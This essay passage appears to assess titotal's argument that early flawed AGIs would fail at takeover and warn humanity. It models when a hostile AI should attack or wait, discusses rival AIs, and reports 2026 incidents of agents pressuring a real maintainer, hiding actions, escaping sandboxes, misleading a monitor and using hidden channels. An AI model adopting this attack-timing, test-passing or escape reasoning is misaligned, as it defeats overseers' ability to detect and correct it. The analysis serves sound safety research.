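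Commercial pressure works against incoherence even in early systems. A reply to the 2023 post pointed out that an AI too incoherent to take over the world would also struggle to compete with more coherent products. Developers want agents that can work on a project for weeks, and the steady rise in time horizons suggests that they are getting such agents. Sohl-Dickstein answers that laboratories work to reduce total error and put no meaningful pressure on how it divides into bias and variance. He may be right about the division, but the success of a long plan depends on the total error, so an agent that made hardly any errors could finish such a plan even if all of them were random.

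## How long the early flaws would last

Developers keep reducing their systems' errors, so a later AGI may not have a flaw that would ruin a takeover by the first one. titotal's last premise is that early failures give people time. How much time depends on how quickly developers, or the AI itself, can repair the flaws.

One critic, commenting on his original post, argued that the early flaws would not last long because AI tends to pass through the range of human ability quickly. The critic cited Go programs, which took only a few months to go from beating some good players to being clearly better than anyone alive. Another commenter added that if people had widely copied the early AGIs by then, or the AGIs had escaped, containing them would take unprecedented global coordination.

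titotal replied that AI improves this fast only where it can practise at machine speed, as it does by playing against itself, or where huge amounts of data exist in a form that machines can use. Self-driving cars took far longer than expected, partly because they have to cope with freak events, and experience of those builds up at a human pace. He expects most of the work of a takeover to be more like driving than like Go.

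### Go and driving

The critic was right about the dates. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. Five months later it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. But the few months cover only the last part of the progress. Programmers had worked on Go since the 1960s, and as late as 2013 a leading program needed a four-stone head start against a professional.

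Some flaws also outlasted the rise in strength. The cyclic attack still worked on Go programs in 2024, eight years after Lee's defeat.

Self-driving cars took much longer to develop. By October 2010 Google's cars had covered about 140,000 miles of public road with a person taking control only occasionally. It took another ten years for Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, to open a driverless taxi service to the public, which it did in Phoenix in October 2020. In February 2026 Waymo announced that it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Waymo estimates from 127 million driverless miles that its cars had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. Unusual situations still cause trouble, and in December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses.

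Rare events slow progress for a statistical reason. On American roads, roughly one person dies for every 80 million miles driven. If a driverless fleet were exactly that dangerous, its chance of covering m million miles without a death would be

e^(−m/80),

which falls to 5% at about 240 million miles. A company therefore needs some 240 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars kill no more often than human drivers do. Waymo can collect those miles because it runs a large fleet and can give every car what it learns from one car's mistake. An AI that plots against humanity has no comparable record to learn from, so in this respect a takeover is harder to master than driving.

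In other respects, learning to take over may be easier than learning to drive. Some of the ten years went on building vehicles, mapping cities and satisfying regulators, and an AI needs none of that to get better at deceiving people. A language model can also learn second-hand from the large amount of writing about spies, coups and criminal investigations. And a car has to be much more reliable. No regulator would license a car that crashed on one trip in a hundred, but an AI with even a 50% chance of taking over would be extremely dangerous. titotal spoke of "aiming for perfection" in his comparison, which is a higher standard than a hostile AI would need to meet.

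### Which skills improve quickly

Mathematics is a newer example of rapid progress. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025, it was the benchmark's hardest level, and the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The failure rate fell from 95% to 2.4% in 14 months, halving about every 2.6 months. Epoch revised the problems in between, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but revisions can hardly explain a change that large.

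A computer can check the answers to these problems, so they suit reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for each success. According to Newsroom America, this method has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of AI ability clearly sped up around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024, but warns that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

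Early flaws would last much longer in some of the skills a takeover might need than in others. The entries below are rough judgements, since nobody has measured most of these times.

| Skill | When the AI finds out whether an attempt worked | Cost of a failed practice attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into computers | Seconds to days | Almost nothing, on test machines |
| Persuading individuals | Minutes to weeks | Little, because ordinary conversations give practice |
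| Making money | Days to months | Some money |
| Developing a biological weapon | Weeks or more per experiment | Materials, and some risk of discovery |
| Hiding a plot from investigators | Perhaps only when they act | Possibly the whole plan |
| Withstanding a military response | Only during the conflict | Possibly the whole plan |

Flaws in the skills near the top could disappear within months, as they did in Go and mathematics. Companies already have commercial reasons to train those skills. An AI could try to fix flaws in the other skills faster through simulation, for instance by having some copies play investigators and others play conspirators. This would probably help, but KataGo also trained by playing against itself, and those games didn't include the positions that exposed its worst error. If every copy wrongly assumes that banks don't share records of suspicious payments, the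 investigators will miss the same evidence that the conspirators fail to hide.

### A rough extrapolation

METR's measurements allow a crude estimate of how long unreliability might last. By Ord's formula, the best public models, with 50% horizons of up to 27 hours, have a 99% horizon of only about 23 minutes. To reach 99% on 27-hour tasks, that shorter horizon has to go through

log₂(27 × 60 / 23) ≈ 6.1 doublings.

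At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, this takes about 22 months, until roughly September 2028. The same formula implies that each further tenfold cut in the failure rate takes about 3.3 doublings, or another year. A model would fail on one 27-hour task in 1,000 after 34 months, and on one in 10,000 after 46 months.

Changing one assumption at a time moves the 22 months a good deal:

| Changed assumption | Months until 99% success on 27-hour tasks |
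|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| Horizons double every 7 months | 43 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before | 17 |
| Today's 99% horizon is 5 minutes instead of 23 | 30 |
| Real tasks are equivalent to benchmark tasks 33 times as long | 40 |

A return to slower growth is a serious possibility. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum essay from early 2026, expected doubling times to go back to about seven months in 2026 or 2027. It argued that laboratories had made quick gains by scaling up reinforcement learning from a small base, and couldn't keep doing so once it took up a sizeable share of their computing budget. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet. Forecasts have also been too low. Before Claude Opus 4.6 came out, Cotra's median guess for the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and she soon decided that she had underestimated AI. METR's 27-hour figure has already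 passed her guess, and it was measured on harder tasks.

The 99% horizon could also grow more slowly than the 50% horizon that METR tracks most closely. A reader of the forum essay thought 80% horizons had grown quickly while laboratories were scaling up reinforcement learning, then returned to their earlier growth rate after OpenAI's o3. Another reader found this odd, because the 50% and 80% horizons had previously moved together. The data were limited, and measurement noise may explain the difference. If the difference is real, the 43-month estimate is the better guide to reliability.

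The 23-minute starting point is also uncertain, since nobody has measured it. Some benchmark successes may not be genuine. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that later in 2026 the strongest models began to exceed the benchmark's range or undermine it by cheating.

The gap between benchmarks and real work is perhaps the best reason to expect a longer delay. Naam calculated a gap of a factor of 33 for OpenAI, which adds only about five doublings, or 18 months, if it stays the same size. But Naam argues that it is growing. At 80% success, the length of task that agents could handle inside OpenAI rose much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart had predicted. If that continues, even 40 months is too short, but four months of data from one company can't establish a trend.

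The threshold of 99% reliability on 27-hour tasks is arbitrary, because the reliability a takeover plan needs depends on its length and on how many errors the AI can repair. The estimate also starts from today's models rather than from the first AGI. If the first AGI appears a year from now and is as reliable as the trend implies, only about ten of the 22 months will remain.

On its central assumptions, the estimate supports titotal's argument against a takeover within days or weeks of the first AGI. It gives little support to the hope that bugs will protect people for decades.

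### AI that repairs AI

Developers could repair flaws much faster if AI did most of the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look at how far this has gone. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. Their conclusions, which Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes at length, are that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

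Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

The 3.6-month doubling time already reflects much of AI's help, so METR's result does not justify halving the 22-month estimate. The estimate would shrink only if that help keeps growing. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more data came in. Zvi says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one, less than a year away. Mother Jones reports that Kokotajlo, who wrote the essay on the conquistadors, now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. If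 he is right, many flaws could disappear in far less than 22 months.

People still supply most of the important ideas in AI development. Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with every central idea they identified in the pretraining of GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said his own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

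A small experiment gives some idea of where agents stall. METR let six models spend up to $10,000 each on speeding up a small language model's training, which volunteers had already made 33 times faster. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. METR estimates, very roughly, that each 1% gain takes $2,500 worth of work by human contributors, so $10,000 would buy about 4%. Stronger models have come out since, and the agents would have done better on easier problems.

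Work that AI can't do limits how much the rest can speed up research. If AI makes a share s of the work k times faster, research as a whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/k).

If AI makes half the research work ten times faster, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of 1.8. Even if AI did that half instantly, the factor would be only 2, because people would still have to do the other half. A tenfold acceleration requires AI to take over at least 90% of the work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents rarely did high-level planning in OpenAI's own data, and that tasks which are hard to automate could hold progress back as they fill more of the researchers' time. A shortage of computing power for experiments could do the same. OpenAI nevertheless aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and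 one of its researchers told the company he had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

This evidence concerns overall progress, but titotal's argument depends on particular flaws. METR measured acceleration on well-specified tasks, where developers can already see failures and reward improvements. Nobody has shown that AI is improving twice as fast at judging when investigators have become suspicious. However, automated researchers might discover a way to learn from much less feedback. People learn to drive in weeks, without hundreds of millions of miles of practice. If an AI could learn from as few examples as a person does, self-driving cars would no longer be a good guide to how long its flaws would last.

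### Flaws that developers keep on purpose

Developers could also try to make some flaws last. For example, titotal suggested keeping AI systems ignorant of dangerous subjects. When a commenter objected that people would still need an AI able to stop other AIs, he answered that this AI could be an "idiot savant", excellent at that job and deliberately kept ignorant of much else.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing text on a subject from the training data keeps a model lastingly ignorant of it. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). To find the text to remove, they had another language model list key terms from 24,453 documents related to dangerous biology. The stricter version of their filter dropped every document that contained at least two of the terms, about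 8% of the main training data. A gentler version, used only in a short final phase of training, restored flagged documents that a small classifier rated harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

The filtered models did poorly on a multiple-choice test of biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after a model has learned the dangerous material, usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. But that is only about one token for every 1,800 in the original training, so an attacker with a large budget, or an AGI in control of its own training, could continue for much longer.

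Filtering also failed to stop the models from using the missing knowledge when O'Brien and colleagues put it in the prompt, as a search tool would. Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, gave some protection. No defence they tried withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied documents.

Later work suggests that filtering could be more precise. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models, and the largest would have needed about 7,000 times as much computation to match unfiltered models in medicine. Even the largest were far smaller than commercial models.

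These results support a limited version of titotal's suggestion. Ignorance can last if the system can't look things up or retrain itself, but an AGI with internet access could read a virology textbook, though the people monitoring it would have a chance to notice. Filtering works on subjects that developers can separate from the rest of human knowledge. They can't easily filter out deception or strategy, which appear throughout history, fiction and business correspondence, and a model trained without that material would be much less useful.

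The commenter's objection that some laboratory will build the less ignorant version is harder to answer. Unrelated skills survived the filtering, so a company that sells coding agents might lose little by leaving virology out, but one that sells to vaccine developers would lose a great deal. It could keep a knowledgeable version for vetted customers, but that version could itself be dangerous, or could inform an ignorant AI that managed to contact it. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that models anyone can download tended to trail closed ones by only six to twelve months. Unless the developers of downloadable models filter too, careful companies can't keep the knowledge out of advanced AI for much longer than that. A legal requirement to filter could solve this, but only if it covered every country with a capable developer.

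## Whether a flawed AGI would act early or wait

Even if developers would repair an AGI's flaws within a year or two, those flaws still protect people from hostile systems that attack before then and fail, but much less from systems that wait for the repairs. So titotal's last premise depends on when an AGI attacks as well as on what it can do.

He puts the success threshold, where a takeover attempt would probably work, far above the attempt threshold, where an AI could start one. He expects unfinished builds to attack first if they are clever enough to escape.

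An AI between the two thresholds is able to attempt an attack but can decide not to. The critic who called titotal's target a straw man thought the gap between the thresholds might be narrow, and saw reason to worry even if it is wide. The critic observed that very few people attempt anything that would put them in jail, and that even psychopaths, who don't care about the harm, wait until they are likely to get away with it. If AI waits in the same way, people might not see the most worrying kinds of misalignment until it has passed the success threshold, whether that takes minutes or a decade.

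The comparison with criminals is fair, but it leaves out how much less an AI may gain by waiting. Someone who decides against robbing a bank will still have a job and a home next year, while an AI that its developers plan to replace next month may have no later chance to act.

A patient AGI also wouldn't carry out a fast takeover. If the first AGI waits two years, people get two years to study it and to build other systems, which is much of what titotal hopes for. However, they would have no warning, so they may not use the time well.

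### A small model of the choice

Take an AI that wants to seize control and can make only one attempt. Let p be its chance of success now and q its chance later. Let h be the chance that, in the meantime, its developers replace it, someone catches it or a rival overtakes it. It reaches the later attempt with probability 1 − h, so acting now is better if

p > (1 − h)q.

If the AI has a 2% chance today and expects a 50% chance later, the choice depends on h as follows:

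| h | Chance of success if it acts now | Chance of success if it waits | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 25% | Wait |
| 90% | 2% | 5% | Wait |
| 96% | 2% | 2% | Neither |
| 97% | 2% | 1.5% | Act now |

The break-even point is h = 1 − p/q, so only the ratio of the two chances matters. An AI that expects its odds to improve from 0.02% to 0.5% has the same break-even point of 96%. An AI that expects no improvement should attack at once if waiting carries any risk, however poor its odds. But an AI's odds can improve even if its abilities don't, because companies may give it more access and trust.

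If the risk is 10% a month, the AI has a 28% chance of lasting a year and a 2.3% chance of lasting three. If it would then have a 50% chance of success, its overall chance is 14% with a one-year wait and 1.1% with a three-year wait, so it would wait one year but not three. It therefore has more reason to wait if developers repair its flaws quickly.

Better monitoring can make people safer even if it provokes an attack. Raising h from 90% to 97% makes this AI attack immediately instead of waiting, but its overall chance of winning falls from 5% to 2%. People would have to weigh that gain against the damage a failed attack might do.

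The AI can also choose never to attack. If a successful takeover is worth 1 to the AI and a failed one is worth 0, never attacking is worth some value v. The AI attacks now only if p is greater than both v and (1 − h)q. When h is 97%, a v of 3% is enough to stop the AI in the table from attacking.

For an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, v is almost zero, because people will never let it do that. For one that wants to do a reasonably good job of making paperclips in a practical amount of time, v is close to 1, so it would rarely find its chances good enough to attack. titotal thinks the second kind is more likely, since a fanatical goal helps an AI only if its conquest succeeds and is a liability otherwise. If he is right, there will be fewer attacks but also fewer warnings. His hope that AIs will have modest goals therefore partly conflicts with his hope that hostile ones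 will fail in public.

### How misjudgement changes the choice

A real AI would have to estimate these numbers, and a flawed one might estimate them badly. With h at 90%, the AI in the table does better to wait. But if it believes its chance of winning today is 20% when it is really 2%, it attacks, with a 98% chance of losing.

An AI that overestimates its current and later chances of success by the same factor would still be less willing to wait than a well-calibrated one, because no chance can exceed 100%. If it thinks it has a 20% chance today, waiting can improve its odds at most fivefold, so it attacks whenever it puts h, the chance of losing its opportunity by waiting, above 80%. General overconfidence therefore favours early attacks, as titotal argued in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*.

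An AGI that knows it is flawed is more likely to wait. One of titotal's commenters agreed that an AGI would have bugs, but expected it to know this and to be very careful about any attempt to overthrow humanity. It could avoid any risky action that it might get wrong until it had improved enough. AI agents are still poor at telling which of their attempts have failed, but to be cautious, an AI only needs to know that it fails often.

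An AI can also misjudge the risk of waiting, and such mistakes would usually help people. It may attack in a hurry if it wrongly believes its developers are about to shut it down, or wait until they catch it if it underestimates how closely they are watching.

When many AIs make such estimates, the ones that overrate themselves most will attack first. Imagine 100 unrelated hostile systems, each with a true 2% chance of success, ten of which are overconfident enough to attack. The chance that at least one of the ten wins is

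1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%.

Relying on failed takeover attempts as a warning would be very dangerous. If each attacker's chance of success were one in a million, the combined risk would be only about 0.001%. titotal's argument therefore requires early systems' chances of takeover to be nearly zero, not just low. A failed attacker that survives can also learn from its mistake, as Hitler did after his failed 1923 coup.

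### Rivals and successors

titotal wrote another post, *AGI Battle Royale*, to answer the objection that a flawed AGI could simply bide its time. He assumes for the sake of argument that most AGIs will be fanatical maximisers, a view he doesn't necessarily hold. Such AGIs threaten one another as well as humanity, since a universe full of paperclips has no room for pencils. Even two versions of one product can be enemies. If developers reward the first version for blue paperclips and the second for red ones, the first version loses everything when the second replaces it. Every new system therefore gives the existing ones another reason to hurry.

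In his model, P is an AI's chance of defeating humanity and N is the number of AIs competing for the prize. If each is equally likely to win the final struggle, an AI's overall chance is

P/N.

The factor 1/N has the same effect as 1 − h. Suppose P starts at 1% and doubles every year, while N starts at one and grows by 50% a year. The overall chance climbs to about 7% after six and a half years, when P reaches 100%, and then falls as more rivals appear. The AI does best to wait until that point. If instead P grows by 50% a year and N doubles, the overall chance drops from 1% to 0.75% after one year and 0.56% after two. In that case, the AI does best to attack on its first day.

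titotal calls this second case the kamikaze scenario. He points out that the AI's initial odds make no difference to the decision, so a system with a one-in-a-million chance would attack just as readily. The slowest improvers would be the most desperate, and people would see a steady stream of doomed attacks. He expects the number of rivals to grow much faster than any AI's chance of victory, but says this is probably a minority view among people who work on AI safety. He also accepts that rivalry hardly matters if an early AGI can become overwhelmingly powerful within months, because few rivals would exist by then.

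An AI could change these growth rates, for example by sabotaging other laboratories or by arranging for a competing AI to attack and fail so that alarmed people restrict new systems. The second method, which titotal considers the most obvious, complicates his hopes about warnings, because restrictions on new AIs could protect a hostile AI that people already trust.

Rival AIs might also cooperate, but titotal doubts that this would last and gives an example with two AIs. If both wait, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one attacks while the other waits, the attacker has a 51% chance and the other 10%. If both attack, each has a 20% chance. Attacking is better whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if both had waited. But if attacking first gave a 49% chance instead of 51%, two AIs that trusted each other could safely keep waiting. The example shows that an alliance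 can collapse, but not how likely that is.

Some commenters thought rivals would bargain instead. One AI that wants red paperclips and another that wants blue ones could agree to make purple ones, or to divide the universe according to their relative power. One commenter cited the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that rational opponents should go to war only in fairly limited circumstances. Another replied that those circumstances, such as hidden information and promises that nobody can enforce, are common. AIs might overcome both problems if they could inspect each other's code, though each would have to be sure that the other was running the code it had shown.

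A commenter on *The bullseye framework* questioned whether early attacks would tell people anything useful. Suppose an AI with a 10% chance of winning attacks because it expects new AIs to stop it soon. The commenter argued that if the new AIs are hostile, humanity is doomed anyway, and if they are safe, humanity didn't need the warning. But the new AIs could be hostile and good enough to replace the old one, yet too weak to defeat humanity, which is what titotal expects. The argument also depends on the AI's expectations being correct, and a flawed AI could easily be wrong.

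People who are more worried than titotal also expect a threatened AI to fight. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a fictional scenario in which the leading company has two competitors only a month behind. In an earlier scenario from the same group, the company discovered that its best model was misaligned and shut it down. The new one explores what might happen if the model resisted. The scenario is informed guesswork, but it suggests that both sides agree on the effect of deadlines, though they disagree about who would win.

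### Two incidents in 2026

No AI is known to have attempted a takeover, but two incidents in 2026 show how current models behave when they get past the limits people set, and how people respond.

The first happened in July at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI gave seven models a hacking exercise on simulated networks. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Nine of those were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code.

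AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but judged that several attempts had nearly succeeded, and had failed because people were vigilant. It has since tightened internet access during tests, and is introducing monitoring that can block an agent during a run and checks that every exercise has a legitimate solution. In October AISI (2026) published a further investigation into why the model had behaved this way.

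The agents were trying to finish the exercise, not to take over, and AISI found no sign that they tried to break out of the test environment. The institute had given them internet access and had switched off the developers' usual safeguards against hacking.

Mythos 5 also acted impatiently. It took large risks for a small gain, though it did try to hide what it had done when someone questioned its code in public. The act-or-wait model suggests one possible reason, which is that an agent whose run will soon end has no later attempt to wait for, so its q is close to zero. AISI also thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards more extreme methods, though some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly.

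*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated replay of the worst case. The researchers inserted as many as 16 pieces of information into the model's summary of its earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When asked directly, Mythos 5 increasingly agreed that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked every time it resumed the task. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. They think its reasoning was biased towards whatever let it complete the task, but say its motives are hard to establish.

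They also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how often each would attack an outsider:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave for holding back in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
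| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or not allowed |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

The last column helps show whether a model might be waiting. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 attacked, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it expected an attack to be difficult. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such a model might attack more often where attacking is easier. A developer who sees only that a model didn't attack can't tell whether it would attack later.

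The newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, so the researchers can't say how much of the improvement is real. Good test results are less reassuring because a hostile AI that was waiting to act would behave well in tests too, though this doesn't mean these models are hostile.

Monitoring during ordinary use might catch what tests miss. Anthropic says its internal systems would have flagged the July behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express's *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). But Mythos 5's reasoning misled an automated monitor in the PyPI episode, so a waiting AI may be less likely to get caught than its developers believe.

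AISI's exercise also provides some evidence on whether AI agents would be rivals. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. These agents had no reason to fight because they shared a task. Different versions of a model may often have no reason to fight either, unless their developers change the goals as much as titotal imagines.

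The second incident happened at OpenAI, which paused training twice in 2026. The first pause followed a breach in July, when models under test escaped an isolated environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its defences.

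The second pause came in September, when OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. A model in training, which was supposed to be offline, had reached the web and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) reports that the model exploited a misconfiguration and that its access was brief and limited. OpenAI resumed training and evaluation on 1 October.

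According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access, requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of development, and has teams of its strongest models continually look for ways out. Business Standard reports that these teams found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some connection to the internet. They also found a hidden way to communicate with one another, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI has since fixed vulnerabilities and added checks for models that try to collaborate.

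This incident wasn't a takeover attempt either. The model got a little more access than its developers intended, and contacting a chatbot gave it no control over anyone. But the model breached a boundary the company had strengthened after the July incident. A hostile AI would need to breach similar boundaries at the start of many takeover plans, so the incident is better evidence about the attempt threshold than about the success threshold.

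### Whether failed attempts would help

titotal tells a story in which failures save humanity. When AIs first become able to conceive of a takeover, each has a one-in-a-million chance of being friendly and a one-in-a-billion chance of being able to conquer the world. Nearly all of them are therefore hostile and too weak to win. Many bide their time, but a small fraction rebel openly and lose. People then inspect the other AIs, uncover more plots, restrict the companies and pay for far more safety research.

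In the next round, one AI in a thousand is friendly, and in the round after that, one in two. The chance that an AI could conquer the world stays at one in a billion, because better monitoring cancels out the growth in computing power. Safe AIs eventually help build more safe AIs and restrain the rest. titotal claims only that this story is far more likely than an accidental AI apocalypse, not that this exact story is likely.

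Copies of one model share its abilities and most of its inclinations, so they are not independent of each other, as the story assumes AIs are. If 1% of systems would rebel openly, the chance of at least one rebellion is 63% among 100 unrelated systems but 1% among 100 copies that all decide alike. Similarly, if one copy can conquer the world, so can the others. Even different models may not be fully independent, because a few companies train most of the leading ones by similar methods.

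Anthropic's replays of the July incident give some idea of how similarly copies behave. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the episode, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. But only nine of its 43 original runs went wrong. Copies in the same situation mostly did the same thing, but most runs never reached such a situation, or reached it and ended differently. A million copies with different jobs would therefore count as more than one independent trial, though probably far fewer than a million.

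Another commenter complained that sceptics predict trajectories instead of endpoints. Sceptics describe one AI that fails to end the world and think they have refuted the pessimists, but somebody then builds a more powerful AI. titotal replied that trajectories affect endpoints, because a failed attack that killed, say, ten million people would lead to precautions that make the next attack harder. If takeover becomes harder faster than AIs become more capable, no AI will ever be able to take over. titotal added that there might be a thousand equally powerful safe AIs to fight every rogue one, or people might ban AI altogether.

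His reply is logically sound, but it requires people to improve security quickly and keep doing so. Each time they double the ability that a takeover requires, they gain as much time as AI takes to double its ability. If AI's ability doubles every four months, they have to make another improvement of the same size every four months.

The incidents of 2026 prompted a real but brief response. According to Business Standard, the incidents and warnings from within the industry brought the safety debate into the mainstream. IANS reports that the White House directed AI companies to secure their systems. OpenAI now supports international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But OpenAI's two pauses lasted weeks, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Nobody died in these incidents, so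 we can't infer from them how people would respond to an attack that killed millions.

People may also disagree about what a warning means. RTTNews' *AI Safety Debate Intensifies After OpenAI Model Breached Hugging Face Systems* (2026) reports that some researchers saw the breach mainly as a cybersecurity failure that better containment could prevent, while others saw a model with the wrong aims. Better containment makes every later attack harder, whatever the AI's motives, but it doesn't make the next AI less inclined to attack.

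Removing only the AIs that attack would leave the patient ones in place. If 90 of 100 hostile systems attack early and lose, and developers withdraw all 90, the remaining ten are the ones that judged their chances more accurately. titotal's story avoids this problem because people also examine the quiet systems and find their plots. Doing so requires a reliable way to tell a safe AI from one that is waiting, and the tests on the newer Claude models show that this is already hard.
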